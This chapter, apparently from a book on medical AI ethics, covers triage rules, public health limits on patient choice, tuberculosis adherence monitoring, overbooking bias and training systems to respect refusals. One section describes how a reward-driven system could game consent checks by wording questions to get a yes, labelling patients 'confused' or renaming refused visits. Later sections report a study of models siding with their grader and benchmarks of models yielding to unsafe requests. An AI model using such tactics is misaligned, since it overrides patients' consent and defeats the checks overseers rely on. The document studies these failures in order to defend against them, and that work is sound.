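Whoever runs a triage system should publish its rule before a crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* recommends a UK-wide framework for adult intensive care, based on wide public consultation. The framework would explain clinicians' legal duties and be reviewed regularly during a pandemic. The Department of Health and Social Care published its *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* on 14 September 2026. For software, the published rule should include the inputs, how the system uses them to rank patients, and how it breaks ties.

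One objection is that doctors who know the rule can exaggerate their patients' chances. They can do the same with an unpublished rule once they guess it, and an auditor can compare their entries with test results. A more serious objection is that public consultation may introduce popular prejudice into the rule, such as the volunteers' view of heavy drinkers. The public should therefore help choose among defensible rules, and the framework should state in advance which facts about a patient no rule may use.

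Disability and expected long-term quality of life belong on that list, and neither should stand in for the benefit of treatment. The system may still consider how a disability affects the chance of surviving intensive care, because ignoring that effect would lead to more deaths. If D's lungs are so weak that D has a 0.3 chance of surviving with a ventilator, the system may use that figure, provided it is based on evidence about D's lungs and not on a diagnosis or a need for help with dressing. It may not lower D's priority because D is likely to leave hospital in a wheelchair.

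A patient who would survive only in a state she would hate can refuse the bed, or have it refused through an advance directive or a surrogate if she can no longer speak. This answers the objection that the bed would be wasted on her. Others think the limit is too weak, because even an honest estimate of survival favours people who have had better health care all their lives. It does, but correcting for this means accepting fewer survivors. In the four-patient case, a rule that always reserved a bed for D would reduce the expected number of survivors by at least 0.05 each time. A public body can choose to accept that loss, but a developer should not make that choice by adjusting a score.

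Patients should also be able to appeal to a person. But a patient who cannot breathe has no time for a hearing, and if appeals depend on requests, they will mostly come from families who are confident and present. The hospital can address both problems by having a clinician from outside the team check every refusal for errors of fact within minutes, whether or not anyone asks. In the example, B's doctor could tell this clinician that the 0.3 is wrong. Arguments about the rule itself have to wait for a later review, which should cover a sample of all decisions. Reviewers have biases too, so the hospital should record whom they move up the list as well as whom the software moves down.

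Finally, triage rules should operate only when scarcity has been declared. An emergency threshold that sends fewer people to hospital to relieve crowding is a mild form of triage, and a ranking tool left running after a crisis could become a routine way to save money. A hospital should look for beds elsewhere before switching the tool on, because one unit can be full while another an hour away has space. The Inquiry recommends tying its framework to set triggers, based partly on a shared measure of strain on intensive care. That measure also helps hospitals take one another's patients.

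Officials may be reluctant to declare scarcity. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, rejected health ministers' position that the system had never been overwhelmed. She wrote in *We coped, but only just* (2026) that "there was clearly overwhelm" and that patients did not always get the care they needed. If nobody declares a shortage, doctors ration care anyway, with no rule to follow and no way for patients to appeal. A measured level of strain that officials cannot play down should therefore trigger the declaration, which should expire after a few days unless the measurements still support it. Donor organs are always scarce, so they need a permanent public rule, and patients should be told about it when they join the waiting list.

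## Public health goals and the individual patient

One patient's choice about treatment for an infectious disease can make other people ill even when the hospital has room for everyone, whereas patients who compete for a bed affect one another only because beds are short. The risk to other people can justify limiting the patient's choice. But improving a public health figure, such as the share of patients who finish treatment, does not give an AI system authority to override patients' decisions.

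### When other people's interests can limit a choice

The main international standard is the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which interpret the limits that governments may place on civil rights. Friedman and Gostin (2023), in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies*, sum them up as legality, necessity, proportionality and use of the least restrictive means. For a capable patient who refuses something, they come down to five conditions:

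- The refusal creates a serious risk to other people's health.
- The measure would reduce that risk.
- No milder measure would reduce it enough.
- A law already in force allows the measure.
- The patient can challenge the decision before someone with power to reverse it.

The government has to show that a restriction is justified, so the patient does not have to prove that she is harmless.

Suppose a bus driver has infectious tuberculosis and refuses both treatment and time off work. He puts his passengers at serious risk, and isolation would protect them. Officials first have to try milder measures, such as sick pay, a mask and treatment at home. If he refuses those too, the law may allow them to isolate him, and he can appeal. They are not allowed to force him to take the treatment, because isolation protects everyone else.

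Saving the health system money does not meet these conditions. Under the Siracusa Principles, a restriction on public health grounds must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick and injured. Even in a national emergency, when governments may suspend some rights, economic difficulties alone do not justify doing so.

Money saved on one patient can pay for another's care. That can justify an open rule about what the health system will fund, but it doesn't justify making someone accept a treatment or a nursing home because it is cheaper. Almost every choice about health costs other people money, so if saving money were a reason to override a patient's refusal, hardly any refusal would be protected.

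### A ladder of measures

Public health agencies can influence people in many ways short of force. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethics tools for decision makers* describes a ladder of increasingly intrusive options, from doing nothing to removing choice. The ladder was not designed for software, but it can help in deciding how much an AI system may do on its own.

| Measure | Example in tuberculosis care | Who must approve it |
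|---|---|---|
| Information | Explaining why treatment lasts six months | The AI may act alone |
| Reminder | A text at 8 each morning | The AI may act alone if the patient has agreed and can stop the texts |
| Default | Booking the next check-up unless the patient changes it | A clinician chooses the default and the AI applies it |
| Incentive | A small payment for each week of recorded doses | A clinician approves the scheme and the AI pays out |
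| Penalty | Losing a benefit after missed doses | An official with legal authority, case by case |
| Compulsion | Isolation in hospital | A legal order naming the patient |

The division depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily the patient can undo it. An unwanted text wastes a few seconds, but a wrongly withdrawn benefit may leave a family unable to pay rent before anyone hears the appeal. The system should also not escalate by itself. If a patient ignores ten reminders, it should ask a nurse to find out why instead of offering money or sending twenty more.

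The intervention ladder is a poor guide to choosing the best measure. *Snakes and ladders*, a critique in a medical ethics journal, argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor policy decisions. According to *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), the ladder wrongly assumes that people are most autonomous when nobody intervenes. A patient who cannot afford the bus to the clinic gains more freedom from a travel voucher than from a leaflet, although the voucher counts as more intrusive on the ladder.

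### Why tuberculosis programmes watch people take pills

An estimated 10.8 million people developed tuberculosis in 2023, and 1.25 million died. The standard treatment is four drugs for two months, then two drugs for four more months. Patients who stop early can relapse, infect others and develop drug-resistant disease. Treating drug-resistant disease can take up to two years, and the drugs can cause hearing loss and seizures. In 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed directly observed therapy, in which a health worker, volunteer or relative watches the patient swallow each dose.

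Observation also burdens patients. In *mHealth for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence*, DiStefano and Schmidt (2016) cite patients who said it felt like "doing time". A health worker who visits a patient at work can reveal the diagnosis to everyone there, and travelling to a clinic can cost a day's pay.

Digital monitoring replaces some of these visits. In 99DOTS, a system used in India, each dose comes in packaging that hides a phone number. The patient takes out the pills, sees the number and calls it for free. A dashboard marks patients as needing high attention if they miss four or more doses in seven days. Health workers text, then phone, and may eventually visit.

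### Models that choose whom to visit

One health worker may have more than 100 tuberculosis patients, far too many to visit. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (Killian, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, built from the records of about 17,000 patients in Mumbai, that predicts who will miss doses the following week.

Unrecorded home visits could mislead a model trained on these records. For example, a woman might miss a week of doses, get a visit from a health worker, and take every pill the following week. If nobody recorded the visit, the model will learn that a bad week leads to a good one. It will then recommend against visiting patients like her, even though the visit was probably why she improved. Killian and colleagues therefore made predictions only for patients the dashboard did not currently mark as needing high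 attention, because those patients were unlikely to be getting home visits.

On past records, the model identified 21% more high-risk patients than the existing rule and would have let staff act before 76% more missed doses. These figures measure prediction, and the researchers had not yet tested whether visits guided by the model improved treatment.

A missed call also does not always mean a missed dose. Almost 15% of patients regularly took their pills but chose not to call, so the dashboard wrongly marked them as high risk. Killian and colleagues found a simple rule that could identify such patients after seven days, so that staff could offer them another form of monitoring. Other patients can call and then throw the pills away. A run of missed calls is a good reason to ask how a patient is doing, but it is not evidence that the patient is infectious and cannot support an isolation order.

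Some models make predictions before the patient has missed any treatment. At the start of treatment, PATO, a tool from the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, flags tuberculosis patients who are likely to die or drop out, so that staff can give them more support. It would be wrong to use such a flag to withhold drugs or impose stricter supervision, because the patient has been flagged only for resembling people who did badly. *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, credits AI tools in the national programme with a 27% fall in adverse tuberculosis outcomes. The figure covers several tools together, so it does not show what any one contributed.

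### Does digital monitoring work?

*The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* (Mohamed, Zary and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 76 studies with 86,586 participants. In randomized trials, digital monitoring multiplied the odds of successful treatment by 1.14 (plausible range 0.99 to 1.30), which would raise a success rate of 85% to about 87%. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Smartphone apps did better, but 99DOTS did not improve treatment outcomes.

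These results are too weak to justify compulsory digital monitoring, since a restriction has to be effective. They better support offering it as an option. A patient who would otherwise travel to a clinic every day may prefer a video call even if it does not cure more people, and patients were generally more satisfied with digital tools. Patients using these tools also reported more side effects, perhaps because they could tell someone sooner.

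Better adherence figures may not mean better health. *The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults* (Jennings, Maraba and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 18 South African clinics. Some patients had pillboxes with alarms, and staff followed up when a box stayed shut. These patients opened their boxes more regularly, but their treatment outcomes were about the same as those of patients in clinics with silent boxes.

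Jennings and colleagues found no evidence that the alarms increased stigma. This is only mildly reassuring, because they asked only patients who had completed treatment, and patients who felt ashamed may have dropped out. After six months, 5.0% of patients with alarms said they felt unclean because of the disease, compared with 1.2% of the others. The researchers could not test this difference because too few patients, from too few clinics, gave that answer.

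### Accuracy, stigma, incentives and the public good

DiStefano and Schmidt propose comparing any monitoring tool with observed therapy on four points. The tool should be accurate, because health workers cannot help patients if they do not know about missed doses. It should not expose patients to stigma or intrude more than necessary. Any incentives should not be coercive, and the programme should balance the public good against the patient's freedom and privacy.

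Accuracy and privacy often conflict in monitoring whether patients take their medication. Sensor pills are very accurate, but other people may see the patch the patient wears, and it could track where the patient goes. Phone calls and pillboxes are more private but easy to fool. DiStefano and Schmidt prefer a urine strip that reveals a code when it detects the drug. The patient then texts the code. The strip is accurate, and patients can use it at home, but only if they have a private toilet.

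They favour rewards over penalties, because a penalty threatens to leave the patient worse off. Rewards can also cause harm, since a patient who needs the money may hide side effects to keep it. Patients should therefore be able to explain a missed dose and still be paid. In poor countries, the payment may need to be large enough to replace lost wages, which removes an obstacle rather than just adding a temptation.

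A lottery is another way to encourage patients to take their medication. In a study of the blood thinner warfarin, patients who took their pills had a daily 1-in-5 chance of winning $10 and a 1-in-100 chance of winning $100, worth $3 a day on average. Patients who missed a dose were told what they would have won. This message works through regret and gives patients no new reason to take the drug, so a programme should explain it before they join.

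A public health programme can use anonymous data to find districts where many people miss doses and check whether clinics there have run out of drugs. Named data are riskier. DiStefano and Schmidt warn that governments could use them to identify patients to detain. A programme should therefore keep monitoring records from enforcement officials unless the officials have a legal order.

Isolation should remain rare even when monitoring is good. The WHO tells programmes to try every way of supporting treatment first. The need for restrictions can pass quickly. The Mayo Clinic Center for Tuberculosis' *Isolation Checklist Documentation* recommends restrictions for most people with tuberculosis in the lungs who have had less than five days of effective treatment, and has staff discuss the likely harms with the patient beforehand. A man in his fourth month of treatment who misses two calls is therefore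 in a very different position from the bus driver who refuses all treatment. A long gap in treatment could make him infectious again, but a clinician would have to examine him to find out.

### Statins

A man who stops taking his statin because his muscles ache raises his own risk of a heart attack, not anyone else's. His family may suffer if he has one, and other people will help pay for his care, but neither is the kind of direct risk to others' health that justifies overriding a refusal. An AI system may tell him about his risk and send reminders if he wants them, but it has no basis for penalizing him, even if he lowers his insurer's adherence rating.

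Software that treats "adherence" as one target across all diseases hides this difference. Even tuberculosis does not always justify pressure. A person with a latent infection carries the bacteria but is not ill and cannot pass them on, so her refusal of preventive treatment is closer to the statin case than to the bus driver's.

### Antibiotics and vaccines

Patients often want more antibiotics than is good for the public. Suppose a woman has a mild bacterial infection that would clear up in seven days on its own or six with an antibiotic. She would recover a day sooner with the drug, but every course gives bacteria another chance to become resistant, which puts later patients at risk.

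The patient's right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to a drug she requests. A health service may set a rule against prescribing antibiotics for such small benefits. But the system should tell her the real reason: "An antibiotic might shorten this by a day. We avoid them for mild infections so that they keep working for serious ones." Telling her that antibiotics would do nothing would be false and would deny her the chance to object to the rule.

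If a stewardship system's only target is fewer prescriptions, a missed pneumonia would also count as a success. The hospital should track serious infections among patients who were refused antibiotics, and clinicians should be able to prescribe against the system's advice. A mild infection may become serious if the woman is pregnant or has a weak immune system.

The public often benefits from more vaccination than a patient wants, and how much more depends on the disease. Measles vaccination protects people who cannot be vaccinated, such as young babies. Tetanus does not spread between people, so an AI outreach agent that urges a tetanus jab "to protect those around you" is misleading the patient.

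An agent may explain a vaccine's benefits and risks, answer questions and offer an appointment. It may book one by default if a clinician has approved this, but the patient still has to consent before the injection. If she refuses, a measles outbreak at her child's school would be a good reason to contact her again, but a clinic falling short of its vaccination target would not.

Some governments require vaccination for school or certain jobs. The agent may state such a rule accurately, including any exemptions, but must not hint at a penalty that does not exist. The decision to have the rule belongs to lawmakers, who can weigh the risk to others and answer to the public for it.

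### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

Other patients' interests also affect how clinics schedule appointments. When someone does not turn up, a doctor sits idle while others wait weeks to be seen. Clinics therefore use models to predict no-shows and book a second patient into those slots.

Suppose a clinic books two patients into the same slot, each with a 40% predicted chance of missing the appointment, and their decisions are independent. Both arrive 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), exactly one arrives 48% of the time, and neither arrives 16% of the time, leaving the doctor idle. If the clinic booked only one of them, the doctor would be idle 40% of the time.

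Double-booking can make patients wait longer. A woman who arrives on time has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there. If each is equally likely to be seen first, she has a 30% chance of waiting through a whole extra appointment. The clinic benefits most from pairing patients with high no-show scores, since two patients with a 10% no-show risk would both arrive 81% of the time. A reliable patient whose score is high because of her postcode or lack of a car is therefore more likely to wait because other people miss appointments.

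*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used data from a large US specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher no-show rate, and found that standard scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The no-show predictions may have been accurate, since low-income patients miss more appointments, but the scheduling methods turned that difference into longer waits.

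The scheduler minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. The researchers' correction kept the same predictions but replaced everyone's total waiting time in that sum with the waiting time of whichever racial group is expected to wait longest. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) compares this correction with other remedies.

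| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard overbooking | About 30% | None |
| Same no-show risk for everyone | None | 14% |
| No socio-economic data in the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Removing socio-economic data still left a gap in waits between racial groups because past no-shows correlate with race. Similarly, leaving race out did not fix the score that used cost as a stand-in for need. The best method requires the clinic to use race openly, and whether that is legal depends on the country and the purpose. This method also equalizes only the groups' average waits, so a reliable patient with a high no-show score may still end up in a shared slot.

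A clinic can instead use the scores to help people attend. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, an English hospital trust used them to decide whom to phone first. In *From prediction to practice*, a study of MRI appointments, high-risk patients missed their scans about as often whether staff tried to call them (21.9%) or not (22.0%). Among those who answered, 18.4% missed their scan, but people who pick up the phone may be more likely to attend anyway. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* cites a more successful programme, in which calls reduced no-shows and narrowed the racial gap. The paper also recommends help with transport and flexible appointment times.

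If a clinic still needs to overbook, it can offer the shared slots openly, for example as an earlier date with a possible half-hour wait. Patients who accept would get something in return for waiting, and those who have to be back at work could choose another time.

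## Training a system to respect refusal without giving in to everything

A hospital's rule that patients may refuse treatment has no effect on a learned treatment policy unless developers build the rule into the training or into the software that carries out the policy's choices. Developers of language models also have to prevent too much compliance, because a model that learns to go along with patients may agree to treatment that would harm them.

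### A sepsis policy that learned only from survival

The best-known learned treatment policy is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. The researchers developed it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. They divided each record into four-hour steps, used 48 measurements to sort patients into 750 states, and gave the policy 25 dose combinations to choose from. Each record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

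The measurements covered age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and past treatment, but not what the patient wanted. The researchers also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because decisions for those patients no longer aimed at survival and the policy would have learned spurious actions from them. That is sensible in a study of which doses save lives, but it removed the patients from whose records the policy could have learned that survival is not always the goal. The exclusion applied only to patients who had received vasopressors and died soon after the drugs stopped. A patient who declined a ventilator and died without receiving vasopressors stayed in the data with a score of −100, the same as a patient who died from a wrong dose.

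On 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, the researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. The gap is too large to take literally. Each four-hour step discounts the final reward by 1%, so a survivor with a full 72-hour record adds about 84 points (100 × 0.99¹⁷). An average of 84.5 would mean that nearly everyone lived, in a group where 16.4% died in hospital. The method gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to make the policy's choices, so a few survivors whose treatment closely matched the policy can dominate the result.

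Later work showed that the policy was far from ready for clinical use. Its developers replied to one critique in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes a study of whether the policy could work in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour and 49% received no treatment. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* treats most output from such algorithms as hypotheses to test, since records show what clinicians chose but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment to check the policy against. A developer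 could add acting against a patient's recorded refusal as a fifth hazard.

According to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, researchers typically train and judge such models with a single reward function, even though the reward represents the goals of treatment and those goals differ between patients. Newer rewards are more detailed but still don't reflect each patient's goals. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA, an organ-failure score, so a policy earns reward throughout treatment instead of only at the end. It would still earn that reward if a treatment the patient had refused improved her kidney function.

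### A penalty or a side constraint

Developers can add refusals to the training in two ways. Let c(s, a) equal 1 if the patient in state s has refused action a, and 0 if not. With a penalty, the policy may act against a refusal but loses λ points each time. Training looks for the policy that maximizes:

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λc(sₜ, aₜ))]

With a side constraint, the policy maximizes the original reward but may choose only actions the patient has not refused:

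maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 at every step

Suppose a hospital values an avoided readmission at 15 points and sets the penalty at 4. Two women have refused a nursing home.

| | Healthier woman | Sicker woman |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission risk at home | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Readmission risk in a nursing home | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gain from the nursing home | 15 × 0.20 = 3 | 15 × 0.30 = 4.5 |
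| Gain minus penalty | −1 | +0.5 |
| What the system does | Accepts her refusal | Books the nursing home |

Both women refused equally clearly, and the nursing home would halve the risk for each, but the system respects only the healthier woman's refusal. The penalty is too small to prevent an action that cuts the risk by more than 4/15 (about 27 percentage points). Patients with that much to gain tend to be the sickest, and they often have the most at stake in where they spend their remaining time.

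A bigger penalty for overriding refusals works only while no gain in the target can exceed it. A 16-point penalty outweighs any possible reduction in readmission risk. But if the hospital later adds deaths to the target at 100 points each, an action that cuts the risk of death by 20 percentage points gains 20 points, and the system overrides refusals again although nobody decided that it should.

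A penalty also weakens when the record is unclear. If a note reads "not keen on a home" and the system estimates a 60% chance that this was a refusal, the expected penalty falls from 4 to 2.4. That is less than the healthier woman's gain of 3, so the system overrides her as well. Under a side constraint, the hospital has to specify what to do when it is unclear whether a patient refused, and the sensible choice is to ask them.

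Some "constrained" reinforcement learning methods limit only the average number of violations, so they do not give this protection. If the limit allows one override per hundred patients, training will tend to produce a policy that overrides refusals where doing so earns the most reward. The prohibition has to hold for each patient, and the simplest way to guarantee this is to remove refused actions from the policy's options before it chooses. Developers should do this during training too, since a policy trained with ventilation available may choose drugs that make sense only if ventilation follows, even for a patient who has refused it.

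Each time the system honours a refusal like the sicker woman's, the hospital should expect 0.3 more readmissions than if the system had overridden her. The constraint would also block treatment in the rare cases where the law allows treatment despite a refusal. In those cases, a clinician with authority should lift the constraint for one named action, and the system should have no means of lifting it itself.

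### How a system can get round a side constraint

If a system is barred from actions that patients have refused, it scores higher when fewer refusals are on record. Suppose it earns 3 points for each patient a nurse visits, and 30 of 100 patients would refuse a visit if asked plainly. A system that asks everyone earns 210 points, while one that avoids asking has no refusals on record, sends a nurse to all 100 and earns 300.

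The hospital can close this gap by requiring a recorded yes for any action that needs consent, so that silence doesn't count as permission. The system then has a reason to ask, but also a reason to word the question to get a yes. If "We've arranged some extra support for you, is Tuesday all right?" raises acceptance from 70% to 85%, the system earns 45 more points. A system that tries different wordings and learns from the results will settle on the one that earns more, even if nobody designed it to.

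The system could also relabel the patient or the action. If it labelled ten of the 30 patients who would refuse as "confused" and asked their relatives instead, it could gain another 30 points. Or if a man had refused a "nurse visit", it might book an "equipment check" and send the same nurse.

These tactics all depend on the system controlling the evidence of consent, so a separate program should hold each patient's answers and check every booking against them. The system should be able to read these records but not change them. People should write the question patients are asked, and the record should keep each patient's own words. Only a clinician should be able to enter a finding of incapacity. The record of each refusal should list what it covers, such as any health worker entering the home.

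Developers should not reward the system for how often patients agree, but that alone is not enough, because a system rewarded for reducing readmissions still gains when patients agree. Excluding patients who refuse from the count would reward the system for getting refusals from those most likely to be readmitted. Developers should instead compare each patient's result with the one expected under the plan she chose. If the sicker woman stays at home, the system should measure her result against a risk of 0.60, not 0.30. It then gains nothing by changing her answer, provided the expected rates are accurate. Someone independent should also phone a sample of patients and ask what they agreed to, because a record that shows no problems may only mean that the system found a tactic nobody had thought of.

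### Treatment policies that include preferences

A refusal removes an option, but patients also care which of the remaining options is chosen. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several goals separate and lets someone weight them after training. The aim is to learn policies along the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another.

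Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tried this on intensive care records with two goals, fewer deaths and shorter stays. They compared three adjustable policies with three fixed ones, most of which were trained with equal weights for the two goals. They conclude that the best adjustable policy could replace several fixed ones, but their results are mixed. With all the weight on survival, that policy scored 0.913 under one method of estimating performance from past records, but the confidence interval was 0.621 wide. Under another method, a fixed policy scored slightly higher at the same setting, 0.574 against 0.529.

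The choice of goals matters more than the scores. Bansal and Sharma treat length of stay as a burden on hospital resources, so their dial trades a patient's survival against the hospital's need for beds. A patient may also want a shorter stay, but the benchmark did not include patients' preferences. A hospital that used such a dial would be setting a triage rule and should justify it as a triage rule.

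Numerical weights are also difficult for people to set. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) instead learn the reward from preferences and prove that preferences can lead to policies anywhere on the Pareto frontier. They tested the method on energy management and motorway driving, not on medicine.

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, come closer to what a clinic would need. Their method uses a questionnaire to estimate a preference H for each patient at each stage of treatment. It then scores a treatment as:

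U = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S

F is how well the treatment works, S is how tolerable its side effects are (higher is better for both), and Φ turns H into a weight between 0 and 1. A patient with H = 0 weighs effectiveness and side effects equally. One with H = 1 gives effectiveness a weight of 0.84, about five times the weight of side effects. The method works backwards from the last stage, so an early treatment gets credit for the later choices it makes possible. Patients answer again at each stage, so the method can account for changes in their preferences.

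In simulations with one decision and two treatments, the method found the best treatment for 87.1% of patients when it learned from 300 patients, and for 96.6% when it learned from 1,000. An older method found it for 70.6% and 77.3%. The simulation generated patients' questionnaire answers with the same kind of formula that the method assumes, but real patients' answers may not fit that formula, since patients may misread a question or answer to please the nurse.

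Another limitation is that the decision rule Zhong and Wang tested uses patients' answers only in training. The finished rule sorts patients by their other characteristics, so patients who differ only in their preferences get the same recommendation. The general method allows rules that use the answers directly, and a clinic should insist on one.

Weights cannot represent a refusal, because a treatment the patient has refused can still rank first. Suppose a man who was once addicted to opioids has refused them after surgery. On a scale of 0 to 10, where higher is better, an opioid scores 9 for pain relief and 6 for side effects, and the alternative scores 3 and 6.5. Even if he gives pain relief a weight of only 0.1 and side effects 0.9, the opioid scores higher, at 6.3 to 6.15. The system should first remove what he has refused and then use his weights to rank the rest.

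### Principles, rubrics and examples for language models

A language model can act on a refusal in a patient's own words, but its training still has to reward the right response. Developers often start with written principles. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec published in October 2026 names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It treats faithfulness as the foundation and instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says they should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. It lets operators restrict what a model does for users but not turn the model against those users.

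Both texts support honouring a refusal, but they are too general to determine how often a model should correct a mistaken patient. They also do not settle whose wishes count when the person typing is not the patient.

Clinicians can turn principles into rubrics, which list what a good reply to a particular case should and should not contain. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, describe HealthBench as a collection of 5,000 health conversations. It grades replies against rubrics that physicians wrote. A developer can use the same kind of rubric as a reward in training.

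A rubric that adds up points can have the same fault as the penalty. Suppose a reply to a refusal earns 3 points for correcting a false belief, 3 for explaining the risks and 2 for describing the care that continues, and loses 4 for making the patient feel guilty. A reply that does all four scores 4, while a brief, respectful reply that only describes the continuing care scores 2. Pressure on the patient should reduce the score to zero, whatever else the reply contains.

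Examples of good replies show a model what the rubric means in practice. For example, a man with diabetes might refuse insulin because his uncle went blind after starting it. A good reply explains that years of high blood sugar are the usual cause of such blindness, and that his uncle may have started insulin after the damage had begun. It then asks what he would like to do. If he still says no, the next reply accepts this, offers to arrange a talk with his doctor about other treatments, and doesn't bring up insulin again. The clinicians who write these examples should include patients who never change their minds, or the model may learn that a good conversation ends in agreement.

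The person or program that grades a model's answers can undo its training to respect refusal. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more. In a clinic, a model might be instructed to respect refusals while its grader gives higher marks to conversations that end in a booked visit. The model could learn to aim for the booking despite the instructions.

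The researchers planted the conflicting beliefs and did not study patients, so the experiment does not show how often clinical models behave this way. It is still a good reason to hide bookings and readmissions from the people or models grading the conversations, and to have them score the offer before they learn how the patient answered.

Developers can also steer a model towards a narrower value. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled them with six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness and moral desert. They used prompts to steer models towards a chosen attribute. This could help a hospital apply a published triage rule, since the rule would be written in words that people can dispute. But it would work just as well for an operator with a bad rule, and "moral desert" could let a model give a heavy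 drinker lower priority. Operators should not be able to adjust a model's respect for refusals this way.

### When models give in to harmful requests

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to yield to the person it is talking to, can look like respect for autonomy. But a patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to any treatment they request. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models give in when they should not.

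*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in the role of an emergency doctor. Another model played a patient who wanted opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a migraine. The doctor's instructions included the guideline against each request. The patient never accepted a refusal and kept pressing for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as fear or a claimed medical study. Each model had 75 conversations, for a total of 1,425.

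Two of the 19 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini, never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. Six yielded in more than half of their conversations. On average, models agreed to the scan in 44.0% of cases, the antibiotics in 37.9% and the opioids in 27.2%. Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist better when the harm is immediate and well known, but the study could not test this. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan 52% of the time, a serious weakness that an average can hide. The choice of tactic made no significant difference, which suggests that developers should train for general steadiness rather than against each argument separately.

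Two physicians who reviewed 95 of the conversations agreed almost completely with the automatic judges about when a model had given in. All the models date from October 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores are out of date.

MedPRESS covers advice to the public. Joy and Farhan wrote 600 five-turn conversations, each built around an unsafe belief, such as the idea that a patient can safely ignore a warning sign. They ran these on 20 models with four sets of instructions, or 48,000 conversations in total.

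| Turn | What the patient does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models could usually identify the safe answer but did not stick to it. Unsafe agreement fell at the third turn, but this was not a recovery, because 46.3% of replies at that turn were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. Many unsafe replies included a warning and then told the patient how to go ahead. Telling models not to be sycophantic cut unsafe agreement over all five turns from 58.0% to 43.9%. Joy and Farhan also let four models reason at length before answering, which helped three and made the fourth worse. Most of the 20 models were small or openly available, and GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate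 of unsafe agreement at 21.9%, so the averages overstate the problem for stronger systems.

The caregiver study by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, tested advice to parents and pet owners as well as to patients or their adult children. Across 450 cases, it measured how often a model that first gave appropriate advice switched to inappropriate advice within five turns. When the caregiver kept asking for a worse option, the rate ranged from 32.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 74.9% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 7.1% on the first reply to 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth turn. Its rate in neutral conversations was 19.3%.

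Practical difficulties were especially persuasive. GPT-5.6 Sol switched in 33.9% of cases when the caregiver only asked for the worse option, and in 65.2% when the caregiver also said that the right care would be hard to manage. Such difficulties are often real, and a plan the family cannot carry out is a bad one, but a good adviser would look for help or another sound option before settling for worse care.

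These rates may be too high. On a sample that two medical trainees also reviewed, a caregiver's preference raised switching by 46.7 percentage points according to the automatic judge, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees. In children's cases, adding an instruction to put the patient's care first reduced switching from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

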